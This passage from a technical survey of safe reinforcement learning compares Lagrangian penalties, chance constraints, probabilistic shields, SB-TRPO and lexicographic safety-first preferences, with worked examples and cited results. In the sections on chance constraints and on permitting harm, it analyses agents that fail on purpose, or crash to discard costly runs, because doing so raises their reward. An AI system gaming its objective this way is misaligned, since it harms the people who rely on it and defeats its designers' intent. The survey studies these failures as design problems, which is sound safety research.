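In the repeated choice between A and B, suppose the system adds 0.1 × (cost − 0.3) to λ after every choice. While λ is below 1, the agent takes A and λ rises by 0.07. While λ is above 1, it takes B and λ falls by 0.03. The rises and falls balance when the agent takes A three times in ten. Switching between the policies therefore produces the right average cost, 0.3, even though the policy for any single value of λ is wrong.

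Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet all requirements with probability one, and that the expected reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible. Here η is the step size of the updates (0.1 above), and B is the largest amount by which one step can miss or exceed a requirement. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement, that B is finite, and that the average over each period is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average. An appendix replaces the third assumption with a suitable choice of period length.

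The guarantee covers only the long run. In the example, the agent takes A on all of its first 15 choices, because λ takes that long to rise above 1. After 1,000 choices the average cost is still about 0.31. A step size of 0.01 would reduce the bound on lost reward tenfold, but the agent would take A on its first 143 choices. This matters little for a robot that patrols for months, but it would matter for a surgical robot if each choice affected a different patient.

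A designer also can't stop the updates and keep the last policy. The same is true of the usual primal-dual methods, which adjust the policy and the multiplier together during training. In the three-place task, such a method took about 8,000 more rollouts to change its policy after the multiplier crossed 1, because it first had to learn the new behaviour, whereas an agent that has already learned a policy for every multiplier switches immediately.

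Calvo-Fullana and colleagues suggest averaging all the policies that the agent followed as an alternative for some problems. This works if the agent picks one of these policies at random and follows it for a long time, but not if it averages the action probabilities in each state. In the three-place task, the agent can meet the requirements by spending two-thirds of its time alternating between R₀ and the other places, a sixth staying in R₁ and a sixth staying in R₂. An agent that uses the averaged probabilities leaves R₁ five times out of six. It spends only about 27 per cent of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, which breaks both requirements.

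In a larger simulation, an agent moved around a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in them, respectively. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the requirements.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a memory of how far the agent has fallen short. It is therefore similar to the remaining dose, except that the agent can make up for earlier excess. A simple counter is sometimes enough. If the state records how many As the agent has taken in the present block of ten choices, and every A after the third incurs a penalty above 1, the optimal policy takes exactly three As per block. A fixed penalty then yields a best policy without any randomness. This works because the costs are certain and the average is taken over time. If costs are random, a limit on every block is stricter than a limit on the average, and a counter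 doesn't help if each run contains only one choice.

### A cap on the chance of failure

A cap on the probability of failure is a limit on average cost in which a failed run costs 1 and a successful one costs 0. For the two routes past the lava, the right penalty under a 5 per cent cap is the break-even value of 100, which again leaves the agent indifferent between the routes.

Control theorists use this to find the right penalty. They add a first-violation flag to the state, solve the task with a trial penalty, then raise the penalty if the policy fails too often and lower it otherwise. Each trial halves the interval that contains the right penalty. Finally, they mix the policies from the two ends of the interval so that the probability of failure equals the cap. In the lava example, the mixture takes the short route with probability 3/8.

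A mixture of policies can meet a limit on the chance of failure and still behave in an unwelcome way, by failing on purpose in some runs. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) give an example with a single decision in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. A machine can do nothing, which takes no effort and always counts as a failure, or it can try, which takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds half of the time. It has to succeed in at least a quarter of its runs. The policy that meets this requirement with the least average effort tries in half of the runs and does nothing in the rest.

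Schmid and colleagues therefore minimise only the effort of successful runs, on the grounds that nobody cares how much battery a crashed drone has used. Simply ignoring failed runs would create a new problem, because the agent could get rid of an expensive run by crashing. They avoid this as follows:

1. The state includes the failure flag and the effort so far.
2. An extra decision at the end of each run determines whether the run counts.
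3. A run that counts adds its effort to the objective and, if it succeeded, adds to the required share of successes.

For a given penalty λ, it is best to count a successful run only if its effort is below λ. The agent can then give up on a high-effort run without crashing. But once a run has used more effort than λ, the objective no longer discourages a crash. Schmid and colleagues break such ties with a second optimisation that selects the safest of the equally good policies.

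They prove that an optimal policy exists that needs only this larger state. The result assumes a fixed number of steps, that some policy meets the cap, and that effort is continuous and never negative, along with some technical conditions on the dynamics. They tested the method on a simulated robot that had 15 steps to reach a target among obstacles, with a required success rate of 60 per cent. The table gives the average effort over 1,000 runs:

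| Layout | Failed runs, standard method | Failed runs, new method | Successful runs, standard method | Successful runs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

Under the standard method, most failed runs use hardly any effort because the robot stays near its starting point. Under the new one, the robot takes tighter routes and needs up to 24 per cent less effort when it succeeds. The experiment treats a missed delivery and a collision alike, but the new method in effect replaces missed deliveries with collisions. A designer who would rather have the robot stay near its starting point than hit a wall would do better with the standard policy, or with separate caps on missed deliveries and collisions.

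The experiment also shows that the penalty λ gives only coarse control over the success rate. In one layout, the rate was 47 per cent at λ = 16, 64 per cent at 18 and 96 per cent at 20.

For continuous tasks, Schmid and colleagues divide the state space into a grid and bound the resulting loss of safety. The bound shrinks in proportion to the cell size, but it is very loose. For the noise and grid in their experiment, a rough calculation puts the bound in the thousands, and any bound above 1 guarantees nothing. The grid had 562,500 states for a robot with only two coordinates, and each penalty they tried took 80 to 110 seconds of computation. A reinforcement learning version, which needs no grid, took 91 to 132 minutes and found worse policies in three of the four layouts.

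### Carrying a risk allowance

A shield can enforce the cap without any price. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds a number q to the state, the probability of failure that the agent may still incur. At the start q equals the cap. At every step the agent chooses its action probabilities and an allowance for each possible next state, subject to two rules:

- The average of the next allowances must not exceed q.
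- No state may receive less than its lowest attainable probability of failure.

At the fork before the lava, the short route needs an allowance of at least 0.10 and the long one at least 0.02. With q = 0.05, the agent can take the short route with probability v only if 0.10v + 0.02(1 − v) ≤ 0.05, so v is at most 3/8. The shield offers "short route with probability 3/8" as a single action, which an ordinary algorithm can choose because it earns more than the long route. A deterministic policy is enough because the action itself includes the randomness.

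The allowance shrinks as the agent takes risks. A failed state needs an allowance of 1, since failure there is certain. If a robot with an allowance of q = 0.05 crosses a bridge that collapses 2 per cent of the time, its allowance after a safe crossing is at most (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.031.

The paper proves that every memoryless policy behind the shield respects the cap both during and after training. If the designer knows the lowest attainable risks exactly, the best shielded policy is also the best policy under the cap. If the designer has only upper bounds on those risks, the best shielded policy's return approaches the best return possible under the cap as the bounds tighten, provided some policy fails with a probability strictly below the cap. Value iteration, the usual way to compute the risks, approaches them from below, which would make the shield too permissive. The paper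 therefore uses a variant that also produces upper bounds.

In six simulated tasks with caps between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the shielded agent stayed safe throughout training and clearly outperformed Constrained Policy Optimisation and a Lagrangian method. The largest task, a version of Pac-Man, had about 100,000 states even after the designers left out the positions of the coins, which don't affect safety.

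Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, extend the idea to environments that the designer doesn't know. Their method limits expected discounted cost, not the probability of failure, and it learns an estimate of the lowest cost that can follow each action. The agent proposes action probabilities with a budget for each action. If the average budget is too high, the shield mixes in the action that looks safest, with probability

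(proposed average − budget) / (proposed average − lowest cost).

If the agent always proposes A in the opening example, the shield makes it take B with probability (1 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.7, exactly the right share to meet the average-cost limit of 0.3. A shield that blocked every costly action would never allow A. Neither would a method, such as Sauté RL, that keeps every run within 0.3.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the learned estimate is. If its largest error is Δ and the discount factor for costs is γ, the expected cost exceeds the starting budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 200Δ, so with a budget of 10, an error of 0.05 allows an expected cost of 20. The error may be much larger early in training, and nobody can measure it directly in an unknown environment. The method therefore guarantees safe training only if the designer starts with a good estimate or a generous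 margin.

A shorter conference version by Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), also called *ProSh*, states the optimality result, which covers only deterministic environments. In a random environment, the method gives every possible next state a budget equal to its lowest cost plus the same surplus, even though the surplus may be worth more in some states than in others. Suppose the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Action A costs 1 in either room but earns 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and the limit on average cost is 0.3. The best policy takes A 60 per cent of the time in the first room and never in the second, which earns 0.30 on average. With equal budgets, the agent takes A 30 per cent of the time in both rooms and earns 0.165. The earlier shield avoids this loss by letting the agent choose how to divide the budget between the rooms.

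In tests on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each, ProSh stayed under the limit throughout training in two speed tasks and after a few steps in two tasks about driving in circles. In the two hardest tasks, which require driving to a goal among hazards, its average cost was mostly under the limit but varied enough to exceed it at times, and it earned less reward than two less safe methods. The conference version describes Sauté RL as comparably safe with lower performance, but in one of the full paper's speed tasks, Sauté RL was safe and earned the most reward.

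### When the limit is zero

This difficulty does not arise when cost is never negative and the limit is zero. The limit then forbids any cost, and a mixture of policies meets it only if every policy in the mixture does, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. In the opening example, the best policy with a limit of zero is never to take A, and any penalty above 1 makes that policy optimal. In a finite task where some policy has no cost, the general inequality gives a sufficient penalty if expected cost replaces the probability of harm.

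Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that when the limit is zero, a learned multiplier can rise but never fall, because cost can't be negative. The outcome then depends largely on the multiplier's starting value, because a small value permits unsafe behaviour and a large one can leave the agent permanently too cautious. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply either, because no policy can have a cost strictly below zero.

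When Constrained Policy Optimisation finds no zero-cost policy close to the current one, it ignores the reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. This can prevent it from learning the best policy. Suppose a robot earns a reward for entering a workshop, where one of the available actions causes harm. The best policy enters and avoids that action. An untrained robot sometimes takes the harmful action, so one quick way to reduce cost is to stay out of the workshop. Wagner and colleagues prove that in such a task the method never raises the probability of entering above its starting value.

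Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share β of the largest possible reduction in cost, and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. In an idealised form and in finite tasks, with β below 1, it converges to the lowest attainable cost and to the highest reward among policies with that cost. This is the same order of priorities as in ROSARL, and it holds even when the lowest cost is above zero. (The cost is discounted, so in that case the method can also favour a postponed crash.)

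The experiments used seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, 5 seeds and 20 million training steps, with β = 0.75 and a limit of zero for the ten competing methods. The table gives the average return, with every episode that included a violation counted as zero, and in brackets the share of episodes without a violation:

| Method | Car Circle | Car Push | Point Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 (99%) | 0.38 (71%) | 1.6 (68%) |
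| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 11 (81%) | −0.19 (89%) | 0.09 (79%) |
| Constrained Policy Optimisation | 0.96 (99%) | −1.3 (93%) | −1.3 (86%) |
| FOCOPS, a related constrained method | 8.1 (96%) | 0.05 (72%) | 2.2 (34%) |
| P3O, whose multiplier rises to a fixed ceiling | 7.1 (94%) | 0.29 (76%) | −0.02 (64%) |

SB-TRPO was the only one of these methods to earn a clearly positive return and avoid violations in most episodes on all three tasks. But in a task where a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit, FOCOPS and Constrained Policy Optimisation had slightly higher average returns and were equally safe after rounding. No method came close to zero violations in the harder tasks, where almost a third of SB-TRPO's episodes included at least one violation. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use.

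In theory, every β below 1 eventually leads to the same policy. In the experiments, raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 steadily improved safety and lowered reward, so the practical algorithm had not converged to that policy, and β worked much like an ordinary weight. The experiments also don't include a plain fixed penalty of the kind ROSARL proposes. The closest method they test is P3O, which was slightly safer than SB-TRPO in Car Push but had a slightly lower return.

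### Should a designer permit any harm?

Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive limit makes no sense for catastrophic harm, because no amount of it is acceptable. They also think that using such a limit confuses what the designer wants with a setting that happens to make an algorithm work. When they gave the competing methods a limit of 15 instead of zero, the agents in the easier tasks became much less safe and earned hardly any more reward. In the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly, but the agents became clearly less safe. The deliberate failures in Schmid and colleagues' example also support the case against positive limits, since an agent that maximises reward will cause permitted harm when doing so earns it more reward.

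Sometimes no policy can meet a limit of zero, as on the routes past the lava. A designer who insists on zero must then either leave the robot switched off or settle for the lowest attainable risk, however long a detour that takes. An airline can't reduce the probability of a crash to zero either, and it would be unreasonable to accept unlimited delays and fuel bills for the next tiny reduction. An explicit cap at least records the accepted risk so that others can dispute it, whereas a moderate penalty allows some risk without anyone having to state how much.

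Other harms are reversible. Schmid and colleagues mention a building that reaches 26 °C in summer instead of 23 °C, and Wagner and colleagues accept limits above zero for wear and resource use. In these cases the designer wants to limit the average harm, and a penalty that forbids all harm would rule out the amount the limit allows.

The objection is therefore strongest against limits that nobody derived from the harm itself, such as the benchmark's usual limit of 25, and against permitting harm that the agent could easily avoid. Under a 5 per cent cap, the robot takes the short route in three runs out of eight to save 8 steps, although a safer route is available. If saving those steps does not justify the risk of losing a robot, the cap is too high. Lowering it to 2 per cent leaves only the long route, which the robot would also have taken under any fixed penalty above 100, without a multiplier,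 a coin toss or a shield.

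## When is no finite penalty large enough?

A penalty above 100 keeps the robot off the short route because the robot has only two routes, and their risks clearly differ. If it could instead increase its risk by arbitrarily small amounts, there might be no penalty large enough to make it choose the safest policy.

Suppose an agent picks a number a between 0 and 1. It earns a reward of a and fails with probability a². If the penalty for failing is p, the agent's expected return is a − pa², which is highest at a = 1/(2p) when p is at least 1/2.

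| Penalty p | Agent's choice of a | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0025% |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.000025% |

Only a = 0 is completely safe, and the agent never picks it. Moving from 0 to a earns a points and adds a² to the risk, so the agent gains 1/a points per unit of risk. For any finite penalty, this gain is larger than the penalty when a is small enough.

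If the probability of failure is a instead of a², the expected return is a(1 − p), and any penalty above 1 makes the agent pick 0. The risk gap is zero in both versions, because the agent can choose arbitrarily small values of a. A positive risk gap guarantees that some finite penalty is large enough if returns are bounded, but the gap is not necessary. A finite penalty also suffices when the reward gained per unit of extra risk has an upper limit.

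### Robots with continuous actions

Suppose a robot drives past a vase on a slippery floor. It slips at most 10 centimetres to either side, so a clearance of 10 centimetres is safe, and each centimetre closer saves it 1 point. If all slips in that range are equally likely, each centimetre closer also adds 5 percentage points to the risk of hitting the vase, so any collision penalty above 20 points keeps the robot at the safe distance.

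Now suppose the slip is the sum of two independent slips of up to 5 centimetres, one from each axle. Large slips are then rare, and a robot that drives x centimetres too close hits the vase with probability x²/200. With a penalty of p, the best x is 100/p. If the penalty is 1,000, the robot drives 1 millimetre too close and breaks the vase in about one run in 20,000. No finite penalty removes the risk entirely, because 100/p is always greater than zero.

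The same thing happens whenever the safest choice lies in the middle of a range and the risk varies smoothly around it. A robot driving between two vases is safest halfway, where the risk curve is flat. A small shift to one side adds almost no risk, so if that side is slightly faster, the robot will drive a little off centre under any finite penalty.

A limit on the robot's choices can restore a finite threshold. Suppose the slip follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and a wall limits the clearance to 30 centimetres. The safest policy is to drive along the wall, where the risk is 0.13 per cent. Each centimetre away from the wall adds at least 0.044 percentage points, so any penalty above about 2,260 keeps the robot there. Digital controls have a similar effect. If *a* in the first example must be a multiple of 1/256, any penalty above 256 makes the agent pick 0.

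Continuous actions are therefore a problem mainly when randomness lets the agent adjust its risk smoothly. Most robot tasks have both continuous actions and this kind of randomness, so designers should expect a penalty to make the risk small, but not to minimise it exactly.

### Agents that are rewarded for randomness

Some algorithms, including soft actor-critic, create a similar problem even with finitely many actions. They give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, which helps it explore. The bonus is the policy's entropy multiplied by a setting called the temperature, α. The entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and ln n when it chooses among n actions with equal probability.

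The optimal policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value, so no finite penalty can reduce an unsafe action's probability to zero. Suppose an agent at the edge of a cliff can step back, or jump for 1 extra point and a penalty of p. If the episode ends after either action and α = 1, the agent jumps about once in 8,100 runs at p = 10. Making the jump ten times rarer requires raising the penalty by about 2.3 points.

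Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that a penalty can still secure any chosen level of safety. They call a policy δ-safe if, in every state from which failure is avoidable, it takes each action that makes failure unavoidable with a probability of at most δ. For any positive δ, ε and α, there is a finite threshold above which every penalty has two effects:

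- the optimal policy is δ-safe;
- its probabilities for safe actions are within ε of those of the best policy that never fails, where "best" includes the entropy bonus.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, deterministic dynamics and discounting. It applies whether or not failure ends the episode. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani et al.) had already shown that, without the entropy bonus, a finite penalty is enough for complete safety.

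The proof of the first effect compares the values of safe and unsafe actions:

1. A safe action is worth at least some amount V_low, however large the penalty, because the agent can avoid failure from then on.
2. An unsafe action is worth at most V_high + αS − pρ. V_high is the highest possible task return, S is the most entropy the agent can still collect, and ρ is the smallest discounted risk that can follow an unsafe action.
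3. The probability of the unsafe action is at most e raised to the difference between these values, divided by α. This is below δ if

p > [V_high − V_low + α(S + ln(1/δ))] / ρ.

The penalty has to grow with the temperature α, so raising α at a fixed penalty eventually makes the agent unsafe. Lowering δ to make the agent safer increases the required penalty more slowly, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. But δ limits the risk of each decision, and small risks accumulate over a run of many steps.

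Designers often switch off the randomness after training and always use the most likely action. With n actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/n, so if δ is below 1/n, that action must be safe. A finite penalty is therefore enough to make this final policy completely safe.

The entropy bonus also keeps the agent away from hazards. Beside a cliff, one of four moves is unsafe, which lowers the highest entropy a safe policy can have from ln 4 to ln 3 (about 1.39 to 1.10). The agent loses some of its bonus there, so it prefers squares with more safe moves. Hao's robot arm needed a potential field to keep a similar margin.

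To test this, Massiani and colleagues trained soft actor-critic without noise on a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot. They then ran the most likely actions with random disturbances added. The pendulum earned more the closer it leaned to an angle of 40 degrees, which it couldn't hold, and received a penalty of 90 for passing 90 degrees. The table gives the share of runs without failure, averaged over 25 seeds with 100 runs each:

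| Temperature α | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, noise up to 1.0 | Pendulum, noise up to 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

(The largest control input is 2 for the pendulum and 1 for the hopper.)

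Higher temperatures made both robots much more resistant to noise, though the trend reversed slightly at the top of the range. They also lowered returns, and some hoppers learned to stand still. The theorem doesn't cover these tasks, because their states and actions are continuous. The hopper results varied widely between seeds, and the paper gives the hopper's penalty as 500 in the text but 300 in a table. The experiments varied the temperature, not the penalty, so they support the claim about margins more than the theorem.

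### Safety first and the continuity axiom

ROSARL ranks policies by risk and uses reward only to break ties. This is a lexicographic preference, named after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before considering the second. A finite penalty, by contrast, always allows some amount of reward to make up for some amount of risk.

Expected utility theory makes the difference precise. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between gambles amount to maximising the expected value of a single number exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

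- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, add an axiom they call Safety First, under which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe gamble. They show in a few lines that this violates continuity. Suppose a robot can take a job worth 9 points with no risk, or one worth 10 points with a probability x of destroying itself. With a penalty of p, the two are equally good when

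10(1 − x) − px = 9, so x = 1/(10 + p).

The break-even risk is 1 per cent at p = 90 and 0.01 per cent at p = 9,990. Under Safety First, the 9-point job is better for every positive x and the 10-point job is better at x = 0, so there is no break-even risk.

Independence extends the rule to cases where no option is safe. We can compare a 1 per cent risk with a 2 per cent risk by removing the 1 per cent chance of failure that both options share. This leaves a choice between a safe option and a risky one, and the safe one is better whatever the rewards.

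Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that, without continuity, preferences that satisfy the other three axioms still maximise expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers compared in order. Here the list has two entries, the probability of safety and then the expected reward. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to sequences of decisions. They find that optimal policies keep many convenient properties of ordinary reward maximisation, which these policies lose when the designer limits average cost instead.

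No single numerical score can represent such a preference when risk can take any value in a range. Each level of risk would need its own interval on the number line, to leave room for different rewards, and no two intervals could overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, and there are more levels of risk than fractions, so there aren't enough separate intervals for every level of risk.

A single score can enforce a strict priority when the first priority is a yes-or-no condition. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) considers an agent that puts permission ahead of its own value for each action, and examines which ways of compressing that value enforce the priority. For example, v/(1 + |v|) compresses any value v to between −1 and 1. Subtracting 2 from the compressed value of every forbidden action then puts even the best of them below every permitted action.

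This works when an action is certain to be forbidden or certain to be permitted, but not when it could turn out to be either. A risky action with a value of 100 scores 0.99 if it is permitted, and a safe action with a value of 1 scores 0.5. An agent that averages these scores prefers the risky action as long as its chance of being forbidden is below about 24 per cent.

The alternative is an algorithm that keeps safety and reward separate and ranks safety first. *LexiSafe* (2026) does this for offline learning, in which the agent learns from existing data. Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed several general lexicographic algorithms in 2022. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* notes that these algorithms have convergence proofs under stated assumptions, but no guarantee of safety during learning.

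Estimation errors complicate all such methods. Two actions with the same true risk rarely have equal estimates, so the algorithm needs a tolerance within which it treats them as equal. In the a² example, a tolerance of 0.0025 per cent lets the agent choose a = 0.005, the same choice as with a penalty of 100. The designer at least sets the accepted risk directly, instead of working out which penalty produces it.

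### What can a reward function express?

Three papers prove more general limits on what Markov rewards can express. These rewards depend only on the agent's latest step.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, the paper proves that there is an environment and a task in it that no Markov reward can express. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

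Another such case is a requirement to do exactly one of two things. Suppose a robot passes two fire doors and must leave exactly one open. Its return is the reward for what it does at the first door plus the reward for what it does at the second. The returns for "open, closed" and "closed, open" therefore have the same sum as those for "open, open" and "closed, closed", so the two acceptable policies can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones.

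Abel and colleagues also give an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists in a given finite environment. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, where the weights are the expected discounted visits to each state. Requiring one policy to have a higher return than another is therefore a linear inequality, and a linear program either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues tested random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting found some tasks that no reward could express. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

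In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove three results under a stricter standard, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just pick out the best one.

**Several objectives.** A single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of them. If two policies do equally well on every objective, the single reward must also score them equally. The score is again linear in the expected visits, and a linear function with this property is a weighted sum of the objectives. A lexicographic ranking that puts safety before reward is not a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases. If reward has any positive weight, a large enough gain in reward outweighs a small risk, and if its weight is zero, reward cannot break ties.

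The lava example shows this if we add a detour that takes 1,000 steps and has the same 2 per cent risk as the long route. A safety-first ordering ranks this detour above any policy that sometimes takes the short route. But with a penalty of 1 million, the detour scores −21,000, while a policy that takes the short route once in a hundred runs and the long route otherwise scores about −20,812. The long route still scores best, so the penalty selects the right policy but ranks the other two in the wrong order.

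**Attitudes to risk.** If two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. A designer therefore can't make an agent cautious by replacing its reward with one whose return is, say, the logarithm of the original return. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worthwhile may depend on how much the agent has already earned, but a Markov reward can't depend on past earnings.

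Some instructions concern what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this instruction by penalising every state with no way back. No single reward can express such an instruction in all environments, unless the instruction doesn't depend on the environment. This last claim is true almost by definition, because Skalse and Abate define the exception that way. In practice, the designer needs a map of the environment to know which states to penalise.

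Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a Markov reward can express exactly those preferences that satisfy the four axioms above and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. This axiom requires that adding the same step t to the front of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. The discount may therefore vary from step to step.

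The idea of the proof is short. The four axioms give every history h a value u(h), and we can set the value of the empty history to zero. Comparing h with the empty history, the fifth axiom gives

u(t followed by h) = u(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

So u(t) is the reward for the step, and the value of a history is an ordinary discounted sum.

Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on average cost can violate both independence and continuity. For example, if the limit is 0.3, action B (no reward, no cost) is better than action A (reward 1, cost 1) because A exceeds the limit. But the preference reverses if each action is mixed with B, so that the agent takes B with probability 0.8 and the original action otherwise. The mixture containing A is then better because it earns 0.2 and its average cost is only 0.2.

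### Is extra state or a tiny risk enough?

One reply to these results is that the designer can add information to the state. This solves the fire-door problem, because once the robot remembers what it did at the first door, the reward at the second can depend on it. Skalse and Abate point out that the limit on attitudes to risk can also disappear in a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way and so contains the whole history.

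Extra state helps when the agent lacks memory, which violates only the fifth axiom. It can't restore continuity or independence. In the a² example, there is no history to record, and the agent still takes some risk at every finite penalty. Bowling and colleagues suggest that extra state solves the problem for an agent penalised for variance in its returns. The extra state can make the desired policy optimal in their example, but such preferences also violate independence. With a penalty of 1 per unit of variance, a guaranteed 3 points is better than a guaranteed 0, but a coin toss between 3 and 0 has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, so it is worse than a guaranteed 0.

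The other reply is that a very small remaining risk is good enough. The earlier bound for limits on average cost supports this, because it also applies to risk and doesn't need a risk gap. If ΔJ is the largest possible difference in task return, an optimal policy's risk exceeds the lowest attainable level by at most ΔJ/p. To keep the excess within r, it is enough that

p ≥ ΔJ / r.

If no policy attains the lowest risk, the same bound holds relative to the infimum of the risk. For a policy whose penalised return is within e of the best, the bound becomes (ΔJ + e)/p. When the penalty is large, a policy with much more risk than necessary therefore can't score close to the best one, which limits the damage from the wrong rankings that concern Skalse and Abate.

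In the a² example, the bound gives a penalty of 1 million for a risk of one in a million, although 500 is enough. With a penalty of 500 the agent earns 0.001 points, and at zero risk it would earn nothing. Few designers would object to that risk in a single run, but a fleet that makes a million runs a day would average one failure a day.

Learning from rare failures is a bigger obstacle than the size of the penalty. An agent that fails once in a million runs has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in about 3 million runs. Until its first failure, a penalty of 500 and a penalty of 1 million have the same effect on an agent that learns only from its own runs, because it has received neither. To reach such low risks, the agent needs a model that predicts failures, or training conditions in which they are more common.
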